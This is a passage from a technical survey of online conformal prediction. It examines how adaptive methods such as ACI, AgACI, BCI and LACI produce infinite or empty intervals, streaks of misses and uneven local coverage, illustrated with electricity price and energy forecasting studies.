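Two stronger kinds of regret close the gap. The first is swap regret, which groups the rounds by the forecaster's cutoff and compares the loss in each group with that of the best single cutoff for the group. In the example, a cutoff of 0.5 would have had no loss on the rounds where the forecaster used 0.4, so the swap regret is 0.05 per round and the forecaster fails. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret and correct coverage for each cutoff imply each other if the scores within each group are spread out smoothly enough. Some such condition is necessary because, if all scores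 are equal, a cutoff at exactly that value has no swap regret but never misses, so its coverage is above the target. Where the equivalence holds, the user learns exactly as much about a given step from low swap regret as from correct coverage for each cutoff.

The second test is the linearised regret of Liu and colleagues, which replaces each day's loss with the straight line that touches it at the forecaster's cutoff. If there are too many or too few misses, the average slope of these lines is not zero, and a fixed cutoff far enough in the downhill direction beats the forecaster by an arbitrarily large margin on the linearised loss. A forecaster can therefore have low linearised regret against every fixed cutoff only if its misses are close to the target. The test also excludes the alternating predictor, whose linearised regret grows as α(1 − α)DT on every sequence where setting the cutoff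 to zero produces a miss, not just when the errors are constant. But ACI passes the test on arbitrary data when its step size is tuned to the length of the run, so the test cannot exclude the uneven coverage at individual steps that ACI allows.

Low regret does limit how far individual cutoffs are from the right percentile, on average, when the scores are independent draws from one distribution and the forecaster sees no inputs. The forecaster then can't know where in that distribution the next score will fall, so it can't follow the scores as in the example. If the density of the scores is at least κ everywhere in their range, a cutoff at distance d from the right percentile has an expected excess loss of at least κd²/2. Liu and colleagues use this inequality to show that the average cutoff converges to the right percentile. Applying it to each cutoff separately also bounds the cutoffs'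 average squared distance from that percentile by 2R/(κT), where R is the expected regret.

If scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, coverage equals the cutoff, and a regret of 50 after 10,000 rounds means that coverage at a typical step was within about 10 percentage points of the target. For the alternating predictor, which uses cutoffs of 1 and 0, the figure is 30 points.

Even on independent data, coverage can be zero when the cutoff depends on the input. Suppose half of all cases are type A, with a score of 0.5, and the other half are type B, with a score of 1. Ramalingam and colleagues note that a forecaster who uses a cutoff of 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B reproduces their first example, again with zero coverage.

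### Limits on the size of the sets

The most direct objection to the alternating predictor is that its sets are too large. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the sets have an average length of 0.9 whatever the data. Srinivas compares a method's average length with that of the shortest fixed interval that, in hindsight, would have reached the target. If nearly all outcomes fall between 0.50 and 0.51, the alternating predictor's sets are on average about 90 times as long as necessary, so a limit of, say, five times the best length would exclude it.

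Unfortunately, such a limit also excludes every method that keeps its miss rate close to α on all sequences. Srinivas illustrates this with a 50% target and two sequences. In the first half of both, outcomes are uniform between 0 and 0.01, so the sequences cannot be told apart. In the second half, outcomes in the first sequence spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, while those in the second shrink to between 0 and 0.0001. The best fixed interval is at most 0.01 long for the first sequence and at most 0.0001 long for the second.

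A forecaster that wants to cover half of all outcomes, whether they shrink or spread out in the second half, must cover at least half of the outcomes in one of the two halves. If it does so in the first half, its average length is at least 0.0025, which is 25 times the best length if the outcomes then shrink. If it waits for the second half and the outcomes spread out, its average length is at least 0.25, again 25 times the best. A smaller starting range makes the ratio larger.

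On arbitrary data, a forecaster can keep its sets short only by accepting several times the target number of misses. Let w be the smallest length that matters to the user and μ the permitted multiple of the best length. Srinivas gives an algorithm whose misses exceed the target, αT, by a factor of order log(1/w)/log μ, and proves that no method with the same limit on its longest set can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For w = 0.001 and μ = 5, log(1/w)/log μ is about 4.3.

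On exchangeable data, a method designed for such data can match the length of the best fixed interval with only a vanishing loss of coverage. But any method that limits the average size of its sets on all sequences must exceed αT misses even on some sequence of independent draws, by a factor of order log(1/w)/log μ or log(1/α), whichever is smaller.

Limiting interval size can worsen coverage at particular steps. Covering half of the spreading sequence with the smallest intervals means covering its first half and almost none of its second. As Srinivas explains, an efficient algorithm must sometimes abstain when outcomes are widely spread, and those may be the days when the user most needs a valid interval. The approach yields per-step validity only on exchangeable data, where the interval that the algorithm for such data issues halfway through the run is also a valid set for the last outcome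 and has the best possible length.

### Adding up the gaps at each step

Liang and colleagues measure the failure at each step as the distance between 1 − α and the probability that the set covers, given the past data and the result of any coin flip. Their regret is the expected sum of these distances, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. With a 90% target, the distance is 0.1 for a full set and 0.9 for an empty set, so the alternating and coin-flipping predictors both have an average gap of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A method with a small average gap must have nearly correct coverage, given the past, on most steps, and its expected long-run coverage must also be close to the target.

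This test needs a probability for each outcome, so it is undefined for arbitrary sequences. Liang and colleagues assume that the data are independent across steps, though their distribution may change. For scores from a model fitted on separate data, they propose a method that restarts when it detects a change. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sum of its gaps over T steps with N abrupt changes grows as √((N + 1)T). For three changes in 10,000 steps this is 200, or an average gap of two percentage points instead of 18.

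With the alarm threshold used in the proof and a 90% target, however, a round that began at step 10,000 would need more than 7,500 consecutive misses to set off the alarm. The theorem therefore describes how the total gap grows over a very long run but gives a user little assurance about any particular month.

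## French electricity prices: infinite and empty intervals

The alternating predictor outputs full and empty sets by design. ACI also outputs them, as a by-product of its update rule. With some common step sizes, several percent of its forecasts are infinite intervals. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) examined this in simulations in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*. They also tested ACI on the French electricity market, where a noon auction sets the next day's 24 hourly prices.

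Electricity is hard to store and demand hardly responds to its price, so a shortage can make it very expensive. The price averaged about 40 euros per megawatt-hour in 2019, but it had reached 800 in autumn 2016. An infinite interval is useless to a trader in this market.

### How a few misses produce an infinite interval

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to 0.055, 0.010 and then −0.035. At 0.010, ACI uses the 99th percentile of the past errors. At −0.035 it would need the 103.5th percentile, which doesn't exist, so the cutoff is infinite by convention and the interval is the whole real line. Each infinite interval raises the level by 0.005, so the level returns to zero after seven of them. At exactly zero, Zaffran and colleagues issue an eighth infinite interval, while the formula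 in Gibbs and Candès sets the cutoff to the largest past error.

A larger step size makes runs of infinite intervals much easier to start, but it does not make them longer. From a level of 0.1, it takes 23 misses in a row to bring the level below zero at γ = 0.005, three at γ = 0.05 and two at γ = 0.1. At any γ, nine successes undo one miss, so a miss that takes the level below zero leads to at most nine infinite intervals.

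The misses need not be consecutive, because the level depends only on how many there have been. With γ = 0.05, the level is below zero whenever the number of misses so far exceeds αT by more than two. After 1,000 days, about 40% of ideal forecasters would have an excess this large by chance alone, so it doesn't indicate that anything has gone wrong.

With few past errors, the interval becomes infinite even sooner. Nine temperature errors were too few for a 95% interval, and in general n errors give an infinite cutoff if the level is below 1/(n + 1). *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes* (2025) also uses this limit. With 50 errors the limit is 1/51, or 0.0196, so two misses make the interval infinite by taking the level to 0.010. After two infinite intervals the level is 0.020, and the cutoff is the largest of the 50 errors. Another miss would then take the level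 to −0.025 and lead to nine more infinite intervals.

### How a run of successes produces an empty set

The level needs 180 successes in a row to rise from 0.1 to 1. The intervals shrink as the level rises, and at 0.5 the cutoff is only the median of the past errors. A run this long therefore requires errors that keep getting smaller, as they might if someone were steadily improving the model.

At a level of 1, Gibbs and Candès issue the empty set, and Zaffran and colleagues issue a single point, the forecast itself. The point also misses unless the forecast is exactly right. A miss lowers the level to 0.955, and nine successes bring it back to 1. If each error continues to be the smallest so far, ACI issues an empty set every tenth day, so the user gets no usable interval on those days even though the forecasts are improving.

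### Why the proof needs both sets

In the proof of long-run coverage, full sets limit the number of excess misses and empty sets limit the number of excess successes.

A user who worries only about misses might want to replace the empty sets. Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, replace them with the model's own unadjusted interval when the level reaches 1. This interval can contain the price, so the level can keep rising. After 1,000 successes at γ = 0.05, it would be 5.1. If the market then changed, ACI would begin to widen its intervals only after 92 consecutive misses. The limit on excess misses would still hold during such a run, because 1,000 successes leave room for about 100 misses.

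### Infinite intervals on stable data

ACI can issue infinite intervals even when the distribution of the data doesn't change. If errors are exchangeable and the percentiles of the past errors are exactly right, the probability of a miss equals the working level. Random misses lower the level and successes raise it, so it settles into a stable distribution around α. Zaffran and colleagues show that the variance of the level is close to γα(1 − α)/2 for small γ. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.047, so zero, where the interval becomes infinite, is only about two standard deviations below α. At γ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.021, and zero is almost five standard deviations below α.

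Their simulations show the same contrast. They generated outcomes from a nonlinear function of five inputs plus noise, and forecast them with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The noise followed an ARMA(1,1) process, in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous random shock. The two coefficients were equal, and higher coefficients make errors persist longer. Each row of the table covers 500 simulated series with 100 forecasts each.

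| Noise coefficients | Infinite intervals, γ = 0.01 | Infinite intervals, γ = 0.05 | Share of the latter where γ = 0.01 missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0% | 1.12% | 9.4% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 2.76% | 19.0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 3.72% | 22.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.03% | 4.45% | 23.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.04% | 6.22% | 17.8% |

The last column is a rough test of whether the infinite intervals came when they were needed. Zaffran and colleagues regard an infinite interval as "somehow justified" if ACI with the smaller step size issued a finite interval for the same outcome and missed. They conclude that γ = 0.05 produces more infinite intervals than necessary. The figures look even worse compared with chance. ACI with γ = 0.01 misses about one outcome in ten, so about 10% of infinite intervals placed at random would count as justified. The actual share was no higher than that with weakly dependent noise, about twice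 as high with strongly dependent noise, and only 6 or 7% with a third type of noise that has a very short memory.

The fluctuating level also makes the finite intervals longer on average. Let Q(p) be the cutoff that covers a share p of the errors, and L₀ = 2Q(1 − α) the length of the interval at a fixed level. For exchangeable errors and small γ, Zaffran and colleagues prove that ACI's average length is approximately

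L₀ + Q″(1 − α) · γα(1 − α)/2.

The second derivative Q″ is positive for most common error distributions, because each further point of coverage requires a larger increase in the cutoff. With standard normal errors, for example, the cutoff is 1.44 for 85% coverage, 1.64 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%. A forecaster who alternates between 85% and 95% covers 90% on average, but the average cutoff is 1.70, about 3% higher than constant 90% coverage requires.

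For normal errors and α = 0.1, the formula gives an increase of 1.6% at γ = 0.03 and 2.6% at γ = 0.05. The paper gives 1.59% and 3.38% with α = 0.01, but the first figure fits the formula only at α = 0.1, and the second doesn't fit at either value. The theorem also requires bounded errors, because the level sometimes falls below zero at any positive step size γ, and truly normal errors would then make the average length infinite.

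### When ACI gives better intervals

The case for ACI is stronger when errors are strongly dependent. In one example from Zaffran and colleagues, each error is 0.99 times the previous one plus a small random shock, so the errors drift slowly and can stay large for a long time. The first 500 errors were the initial sample, and the methods predicted the next 500. With a fixed level (γ = 0), coverage was 72.6%, even though the sample of past errors was updated at every step. ACI covered 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05.

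The fixed-level method missed long runs of outcomes when the errors grew. ACI adapted to most of these, but it narrowed its intervals so much in calmer periods that it missed some outcomes whose errors were small by past standards. Coverage of 92% over 500 steps means ten fewer misses than the target, so the working level at γ = 0.05 must have ended at about 0.6, where the cutoff is only the 40th percentile of recent errors.

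In longer simulations of this kind, some adaptation shortened the average interval when dependence was strong. The best step size was zero for independent errors, rose with moderate dependence and fell again when dependence was very strong. To choose the best step size, a user would have to know how strongly the errors depend on each other.

Zaffran and colleagues predicted the real prices for every day of 2019, using a separate random forest for each hour of the day. The inputs were forecast consumption, the day of the week, and the prices one day and one week earlier. Each prediction used the previous three years of data, the first half to train the forest and the second half to build the sample of errors. The year had few price peaks, so the fixed-level method covered more than 90% of outcomes. ACI with γ = 0.01 or 0.05 had correct coverage and the smallest median interval length of all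 the methods. On these data, its advantage came from narrowing intervals that were too wide.

### How to measure the length of an infinite interval

A single infinite interval makes the average length infinite, so comparing methods requires another measure. The median is finite as long as fewer than half the intervals are infinite, but it does not reflect how many there are. Zaffran and colleagues also report an average after what they call imputation, in which they replace each infinite limit with the forecast plus or minus the largest error in the test period. The imputed interval always covers, but it relies on outcomes that nobody knew at the time, so it is more useful than the one the user received.

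The choice between median and imputed average length can reverse a ranking. Suppose one method always produces intervals of length 12, while another produces 94 intervals of length 10 and six infinite ones, and the largest error is 30. The second method has the better median, 10 against 12, but its average is 13 when each infinite interval is assigned a length of 60, twice the largest error.

Something similar happened in the simulations. With noise coefficients from 0.8 to 0.95, raising γ above 0.01 reduced the median length, which made larger steps look better, but the imputed average length grew with γ. Imputation also made ACI at γ = 0.05 compare less favourably with other methods. The 2019 price results use the median, so ACI's first place there shows that its typical interval was short, but the median would not reveal a moderate number of infinite intervals.

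A third convention leaves infinite intervals out of the average. *Bellman Conformal Inference* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare ACI with two later methods. On one series of stock volatility, ACI has the shortest average length, 6.50, against 6.75 for the paper's own method. But 8.85% of ACI's intervals were infinite, while the paper's method had none. If each infinite interval were counted as about 9.4 units long, ACI's average would no longer be the shortest. Electricity prices allow a more natural solution because market rules limit them. The full set is then the range of permitted prices, and its length can be included in the average.

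### The same market in 2020 and 2021

Dutot and colleagues returned to French prices for the two years of the pandemic and the start of the gas crisis. They added nuclear power availability to the inputs and compared several quantile regression methods, which forecast the limits of an interval directly. Prices rose sharply from September 2021 and became much more volatile. After that, none of these methods reached its target coverage on its own.

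Ordinary split conformal prediction did not solve the problem, even with regular updates. It fits the model on the older part of the data and measures errors on the newer part, so some errors come from days long after the training period. Dutot and colleagues instead refitted the model before each day in the newer part, so every error came from a one-day-ahead forecast, the kind they needed to make. With the linear model, this restored the target coverage before September 2021 and brought it much closer to the target afterwards.

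Adding AgACI, which combines several versions of ACI, improved coverage further but still left it below the target in late 2021. The best results came from a weighted average of AgACI intervals across different models and training periods. In the last months of the year the weights became almost equal because every model's forecasts were poor. These results are for coverage and average interval length, and the average is finite because AgACI replaces infinite limits with finite ones.

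### Averaging several step sizes

Zaffran and colleagues designed AgACI so that users would not have to choose the step size γ. It runs ACI with many step sizes at once, 30 in their main comparison, and averages the lower and upper limits separately, with weights that depend on each version's past pinball loss. Since the averaging rule needs finite numbers, AgACI first replaces infinite limits with fixed thresholds. In the simulations, it covered at least 89.8% of outcomes at every noise setting, and its intervals had the shortest median length among the methods with valid coverage. A simpler rule, which picked the step size with the shortest intervals among those with adequate past coverage, covered too few outcomes.

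No theorem guarantees long-run coverage for AgACI, so the evidence for its coverage is empirical. Each version of ACI has a long-run guarantee, but the average of their intervals may not. Suppose the target is 50%, the error is 6 every day, and two forecasters alternate between cutoffs of 10 and 0 on opposite days. Each covers half the outcomes, but the average of their cutoffs is always 5, so the averaged interval never covers the outcome. This example does not show that AgACI will fail in practice, and it did not fail in the simulations.

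### Clipping the level or the interval

Programmers can also avoid levels outside the range from 0 to 1 by clipping them, so that a level of −0.035 becomes 0. This removes the guarantee, even if ACI still issues a full set at zero. The negative part of the level records misses that still have to be made up for, and clipping erases it. With γ = 0.05 and a few hundred past errors, the full set at zero covers the outcome and the level rises to 0.005, where the interval is finite. If the next outcome falls outside that interval, the level drops to −0.040 and the program resets it to zero. The method can therefore miss every other day, a rate of 50% instead of 10%. Without clipping, eight or nine full sets would have followed each miss.

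A minimum above zero, such as the 0.001 in Han and Lin's volatility forecasts, can rule out full sets, and outcomes beyond the largest interval could then cause a miss every day. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) accounts for clipping in its error bound, though for a different method, which works in periods that double in length. One term in the bound covers the case in which earlier coverage was so low that even perfect coverage in the next period could not restore the average. For example, if coverage was 70% in the first half of a run and the target is 90%, the second half would need 110%, but even 100% would bring the overall average to only 85%. The paper proves that this term shrinks over time for its own method.

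Clipping the interval while leaving the level alone is safer when outcomes have a known range. If prices cannot exceed a legal maximum, clipping the interval there removes no possible outcome, and ACI keeps its guarantee. A limit based on experience is riskier. If a trader set it at 200 euros after looking only at 2019, a price of 800 would be a miss. If such prices continued, the level would keep falling without widening the intervals.

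### Tracking the cutoff directly

The version of ACI that updates the score cutoff directly does not use percentiles, so it cannot move past the highest or lowest one. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) recommends this version partly because it does not issue infinite sets after a series of misses. The version's long-run guarantee requires bounded scores, although the user does not have to know the bound. The original ACI does not need this assumption because it replaces each score with its rank among past scores, which always lies between 0 and 1.

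A method without infinite sets can take longer to recover from a sudden change. If errors jump from 2 to 50 and η = 1, each miss raises the cutoff by 0.9, so the method needs 54 misses to catch up. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent score, which would reduce the number of misses to 11. If errors keep growing faster than the cutoff can rise, a method with a fixed η will keep missing indefinitely.

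Empty sets also remain possible with this method, because an absolute error is never negative and a cutoff below zero therefore excludes every outcome. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026), which combines several controllers of this type, replaces negative cutoffs with zero, so the smallest possible set contains only the forecast. It changes only the final cutoff and counts misses and successes as before.

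To cover unbounded scores as well, Angelopoulos and colleagues add a correction based on the total number of excess misses. One version uses the tangent function, which grows slowly at first and then goes to infinity. Full sets are therefore still possible in extreme cases, but they are rare because the limit is loose. With the formula for the settings that Yang and colleagues take from the paper, the correction becomes infinite after 1,000 steps only if misses exceed αT by about 124. For ACI with γ = 0.05, an excess of two is enough. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker, and even over a million steps it allows the miss rate to differ from its target by almost seven percentage points.

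*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses another weakness of these updates, which treat a narrow miss and an empty set alike. Its method adds a term that depends on the distance between the score and the cutoff. One theorem limits misses to one in every N = ⌊1/α⌋ steps, but for α = 0.1 it requires a step size more than 20 times the largest possible score B. A single miss then raises the cutoff by more than 18B, so the next several sets contain every possible outcome, much as they do for the alternating predictor. A second theorem allows ordinary step sizes, but its bound includes an error that does not shrink as the run gets longer. Users can make this error small only by choosing a very smooth version of the new term.

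### Planning ahead

Yang and colleagues try to prevent infinite intervals by looking several steps ahead. Their method, Bellman conformal inference (BCI), uses a model's forecasts for the next three days, for example, and considers how long the interval for each day would be at every possible level. It then chooses the levels that minimise

expected total length + λ_t × expected excess of the miss rate over α.

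BCI uses only the first day's level and repeats the calculation the next day. The weight λ_t rises by γ(1 − α) after a miss and falls by γα after a success, so recent misses give coverage more weight relative to length. If λ_t reaches a maximum, λ_max, BCI issues the full set. If it falls to zero or below, misses carry no penalty and BCI issues the empty set. The proof of long-run coverage is therefore the same as for ACI and does not depend on forecast quality. Over any block of steps, the number of misses differs from its target by at most (1 + c)/c, where c = γ/λ_max. For ACI the corresponding limit is (1 + γ)/γ.

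The experiments used daily stock returns, stock volatility and Google searches for "deep learning", with a target miss rate of 10%. At γ = 0.1, 2.8% of ACI's intervals were infinite for the Google data, 2.9% for one series of returns and 8.9% for one series of volatility. Neither BCI with a three-day horizon nor the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues produced any infinite intervals in these cases. BCI's finite intervals were also shorter on the Google data, averaging 4.8 against 6.4 for ACI. To make BCI's coverage about as stable as ACI's, Yang and colleagues chose its step size using the full dataset, which a user would not have in advance.

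The starting point may explain part of the difference. ACI with γ = 0.1 and a starting level of 0.1 issues infinite intervals as soon as misses exceed αT by more than one. BCI starts with λ at 1% of its maximum, so with c = 0.1 it would allow almost ten excess misses before issuing one. It thus has fewer infinite intervals, but also a looser limit on misses from the start. Infinite intervals also became more common when the horizon was seven to nine days instead of three, reaching 5 to 6% for the Google data and one of the volatility series, while the finite intervals became only slightly shorter.

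ACI produced no infinite intervals in these experiments once Yang and colleagues reduced γ to 0.008. On the Google data, its average miss rate stayed close to 10%, but the standard deviation of the miss rate over 500-day windows rose from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

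## Wind and power data: many misses in a row

With a small step size, ACI rarely produces an infinite interval but takes longer to widen its sets when errors suddenly grow. Consecutive misses can occur until the sets are wide enough. This matters to a grid operator who decides every day how much reserve capacity to hold, because good coverage in spring does not make up for ten missed hours today. ACI's update rule limits the number of misses in a short period only very loosely.

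### The miss rate within a window

The telescoping sum behind the long-run guarantee works over any stretch of time. Take W consecutive steps with M misses among them, and let α_start and α_end be the working levels before and after. Adding up the updates gives α_end = α_start + γ(αW − M), so

M/W − α = (α_start − α_end)/(γW).

*Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026), a study of energy forecasts, derives the same identity. For any data, the number of misses beyond the target equals the fall in the working level divided by the step size γ. A small γ therefore lets many misses accumulate before the level moves much.

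Suppose ACI makes hourly forecasts with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, starts the day at a level of 0.1, and misses 12 hours out of 24. That is 9.6 more misses than the target rate allows, so the level falls by 0.048, to 0.052. ACI has only moved from the 90th to about the 95th percentile of past errors. The level then takes 96 hours without a miss to return to 0.1.

Since the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ, it can fall by at most 1 + 2γ. The miss rate in a window of W steps can therefore exceed its target by at most (1 + 2γ)/(γW), which is 202/W at γ = 0.005. Over 24 steps this bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit the miss rate at all. Over 500 steps it allows an excess of 40 percentage points, and it falls to 10 points only at 2,020 steps, or twelve weeks of hourly forecasts. By comparison, the miss rate of an ideal forecaster with independent misses has a standard deviation of 6.1 points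 over 24 steps, 1.3 over 500 and 0.7 over 2,020. ACI's coverage of stock volatility over 500 days stayed about as close to its target as an ideal forecaster's would, but this does not follow from the identity.

At γ = 0.05, the bound is 22/W, which falls to 10 percentage points after 220 steps. With this γ, 23 of the 24 sets in a window could still miss, and infinite intervals become more common.

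### The longest possible streak

At γ = 0.005, 23 misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to below zero. ACI then outputs the full set, which ends the streak.

A higher starting level allows a longer streak of misses. The highest level ACI can reach here is 1.0005, and falling from there to below zero takes 223 misses in a row. Climbing that high from 0.1 takes about 1,800 successes, so this could happen if errors shrank for months and then grew every hour. The overall miss rate would be 11%, close to the 10% target, even though the forecasts had just failed for more than nine days without a break.

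Streaks this long would practically never occur if misses were independent with probability 0.1, because each additional miss makes a streak ten times rarer. On average, 10,000 steps would contain about one streak of four or more misses, and a streak of 23 would take on the order of 10²³ steps to appear. ACI limits how long a streak can be and the ideal forecaster does not, but the limit is so high that a forecaster with independent misses would almost never reach it.

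On arbitrary data, a method that uses no randomness can guarantee an end to a streak of misses only by issuing the full set. A user who can't tolerate more than three misses in a row could therefore issue the full set after three consecutive misses. An ideal forecaster would do this about once in 1,100 steps. ACI would keep its long-run guarantee under this rule, because three misses lower the level far more than one full set raises it. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a limit on total misses that holds after every step. Such a limit restricts streaks less directly, because a long run of successes can leave room for many consecutive misses.

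### Counting consecutive misses

In *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022) propose a counter that rises by one at each miss and returns to zero at each success. They average its value over all steps. A streak of L misses adds 1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2 to the total, so ten misses in a row add as much as 55 isolated misses. They also report the mean length of the streaks.

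If misses are independent, the average counter is α/(1 − α) and the mean streak length is 1/(1 − α). For 90% coverage, these ideal values are 1/9 and about 1.11. The paper uses an example of 15 forecasts, three of which miss, to show how these measures differ from coverage. Coverage is 80% wherever the misses fall, but the mean streak length is 1.5 if exactly two of them are consecutive and 3 if all three are.

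Values below the ideal do not indicate better forecasts. A mean streak length of exactly 1 means a success follows every miss, which independent misses would not produce. The alternating predictor, with its nine full sets and one empty set, has a mean streak length of 1 and an average counter of 0.1, both below the ideal. A user therefore has to read both measures alongside set size.

El Halabi and Brandt instead report the largest difference between the miss rate and its target in any window of 100 or 250 steps. This measure does not require the misses to be consecutive.

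Feldman and colleagues tested their measures on five series: electricity consumption in the city of Tetouan, the energy use of household appliances, traffic on an interstate highway, German wind power and French electricity prices. A neural network, which they kept training as outcomes arrived, estimated the 5th and 95th percentiles of the next outcome. Their method, Rolling RC, moves both limits outwards by a margin θ and then updates the margin:

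θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ(loss_t − r),

where r is the target for the average loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a success, this is the version of ACI that tracks the cutoff directly. The same telescoping argument works for any bounded loss that is below r for the full set and above r for the empty set.

Over the 12,000 evaluation steps, the intervals reached their 90% coverage target, but the average counter was above 1/9, so misses came in a row more often than independent misses would. Feldman and colleagues then used the counter as the loss, with a target of r = 1/9. The average counter fell to this target, and coverage remained valid. The target guarantees long-run coverage of at least 88.9%, because the counter is at least 1 at every miss, so the miss rate cannot exceed the counter's average.

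Using the counter as the loss shortens streaks of misses because each consecutive miss widens the interval by more than the one before. The k-th consecutive miss raises the margin by γ(k − 1/9), while the ordinary update raises it by 0.9γ on every miss. Widening the margin by 50γ therefore takes ten consecutive misses with the counter, compared with 56 under the ordinary update.

The method controls an average, however, so it can still permit a long streak. Over 12,000 steps, an average of 1/9 allows the counter values to total 1,333, and a single streak of 51 misses would use up nearly all of that. Only the full set limits streaks absolutely, and the method outputs it only when the margin exceeds 9,999, a threshold Feldman and colleagues deliberately set very high. If the margin started at −9,999 and γ were 0.1, a streak could last about 630 steps with the counter as the loss and about 222,000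 with the ordinary update. Actual streaks would normally end much sooner, when the interval became wide enough to contain the outcomes. The theorem assumes a cap on the counter, but the experiments omitted it because the counter stayed low.

### Nine energy series in 24-step windows

Sanchela and Anand ask how often coverage reaches 90% within a window of 24 forecasts. They use six wind power series from Germany and China, two solar power series from India and one hydropower series from Bangladesh. The window spans one day for hourly data and 24 days for the hydropower series, which is daily.

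The paper opens with a wind forecast that covers 90.2% of 1,000 outcomes overall but only 54.7% in selected 24-hour windows. The intervals come from a quantile model without conformal adjustment, so this example doesn't show how ACI performs. Across the nine series in the main experiments, such models covered between 43% and 92% of outcomes. ACI brought coverage to between 88% and 91% on every series.

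In a window of 24 forecasts, coverage of at least 90% means at most two misses. With γ = 0.001 and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, ACI met this standard in 61% of windows on average. An ideal forecaster, whose misses are independent with probability 0.1, would meet it in only 56% of windows. ACI therefore did slightly better than the ideal on this measure, though Sanchela and Anand take the 61% as a sign of poor local performance.

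Clustering can raise the share of windows on target because it leaves more windows without any misses. If a forecaster's 100 misses in 1,000 steps formed a single streak, about 88% of its windows would be on target. The paper's other measure, the average shortfall below 90%, reflects such clusters better. It counts a window on target as zero and a window with 80% coverage as ten points. ACI's shortfall averaged 4.2 points across the nine series, compared with 2.5 for independent misses. ACI thus had slightly fewer windows below target than independent misses would produce, but those windows fell considerably further below it.

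The windows that end in a miss also show clustering. Independent misses would give these windows an average shortfall of 4.6 points, but ACI's was 11. It was 6 points on one of the German wind series and 22 on one of the solar series. Larger steps reduced the average to 9 points at γ = 0.004, 8 at 0.008 and 7 at 0.016. This agrees with the identity, since a larger γ makes the level respond more strongly to the same excess of misses.

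Sanchela and Anand instead emphasise that at 61% of ACI's misses, the shortfall over the last 24 steps was above its recent average. This is weak evidence of clustering because every miss tends to raise the local shortfall, even if misses are independent. The share also stayed at about 62% when larger step sizes reduced the clustering.

In a simulation, ACI missed 54, 52 and 50 outcomes in the first 180 steps after three sudden increases in noise, each to two to three times its previous size, instead of the intended 18. In later windows of the same length, after ACI had had time to adapt, it missed between 11 and 16. The working level contributed little to this recovery because, by the identity, 36 excess misses at γ = 0.001 lower it by only 0.036. ACI took its cutoff from the last 300 errors, so most of the recovery must have come from new, larger errors replacing the old ones in that sample.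 At this step size, a streak of misses that began at a level of 0.1 could last 112 steps before ACI issued the full set.

### Giving more weight to misses in bad windows

Sanchela and Anand propose a modified update, LACI, that replaces err_t with a weighted average of past misses and successes. Each step's weight is proportional to the shortfall over the 24 steps up to it, and falls by 5% for each step into the past. Misses in a bad stretch therefore affect the level more than isolated ones.

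In the simulation, LACI covered 85.6% of outcomes in the 180 steps after each increase in noise, a clear improvement over ACI's 70% to 72%. Its intervals were 26% to 38% wider than ACI's, at a time when wider intervals were needed.

On the energy series, LACI raised the share of windows on target from 61% to 72%, but it also covered about 93% of outcomes overall instead of 90%. Independent misses at a rate of 7% would put 77% of windows on target, so higher overall coverage could explain the whole improvement. A comparison with ordinary ACI at a 93% target would help separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one. LACI's intervals were 11% to 25% wider than ACI's on seven of the series, 4% wider on the hydropower series and 57% wider on one of the solar series.

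The weighting helps explain the higher coverage. Bad stretches contain more misses, so giving them more weight raises the weighted miss rate above the actual one. If the update holds the weighted rate near 10%, the actual rate must be lower.

The theoretical case for LACI is limited. Sanchela and Anand show that LACI lowers the level further than a version of ACI weighted only by recency if nearly every past miss came at a time of above-average shortfall. On the energy series, only 55% to 78% of misses did. Even when the condition holds, a lower level only widens the set, which ensures that the next forecast is no worse but not that it is better. They prove that the recency-weighted version keeps ACI's long-run guarantee, but they don't prove this for LACI.

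They also estimate what better local coverage is worth to a power company that must pay when it delivers less than it promised. They set the cost of each step at €200 times the shortfall, as a fraction, plus €0.10 per unit of interval width. In the cost table, LACI has the lowest cost of four methods on six of eight series, although the number given in the text is five. Its cost was 15% to 57% lower than ACI's on those six series and 7% higher on one solar series.

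These savings depend heavily on the assumed prices and the units of the data. On one of the Chinese wind series, LACI's average width was 0.33, which cost about three cents, while its shortfall cost about four euros. An interval ten times as wide that never missed would have cost only 33 cents, so the cost function favours very wide intervals on this series. On the second solar series, where widths run into the thousands, it favours narrow ones. The cost table leaves this series out, but at the same prices LACI would have cost about 55% more than ACI.

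### Low regret in every window

A method can have low regret over a whole run despite a bad week. Two methods limit regret within shorter windows.

DtACI, the successor to ACI, runs several step sizes in parallel. Gibbs and Candès bound its expected average loss over any window whose length W is chosen in advance. This loss can exceed the average loss of any sequence of working levels by at most the sum of two terms, one of order √(log W/W) and one that grows with how much the levels in that sequence change.

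The bound is weak for windows of practical length. The theorem requires one of the step sizes to be slightly greater than 1, so the bound over 500 steps exceeds 0.7 per step even if the best level never moves. A forecaster who always issues the full set never loses more than 0.1 per step on this scale. The largest step size in the experiments was 0.128, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

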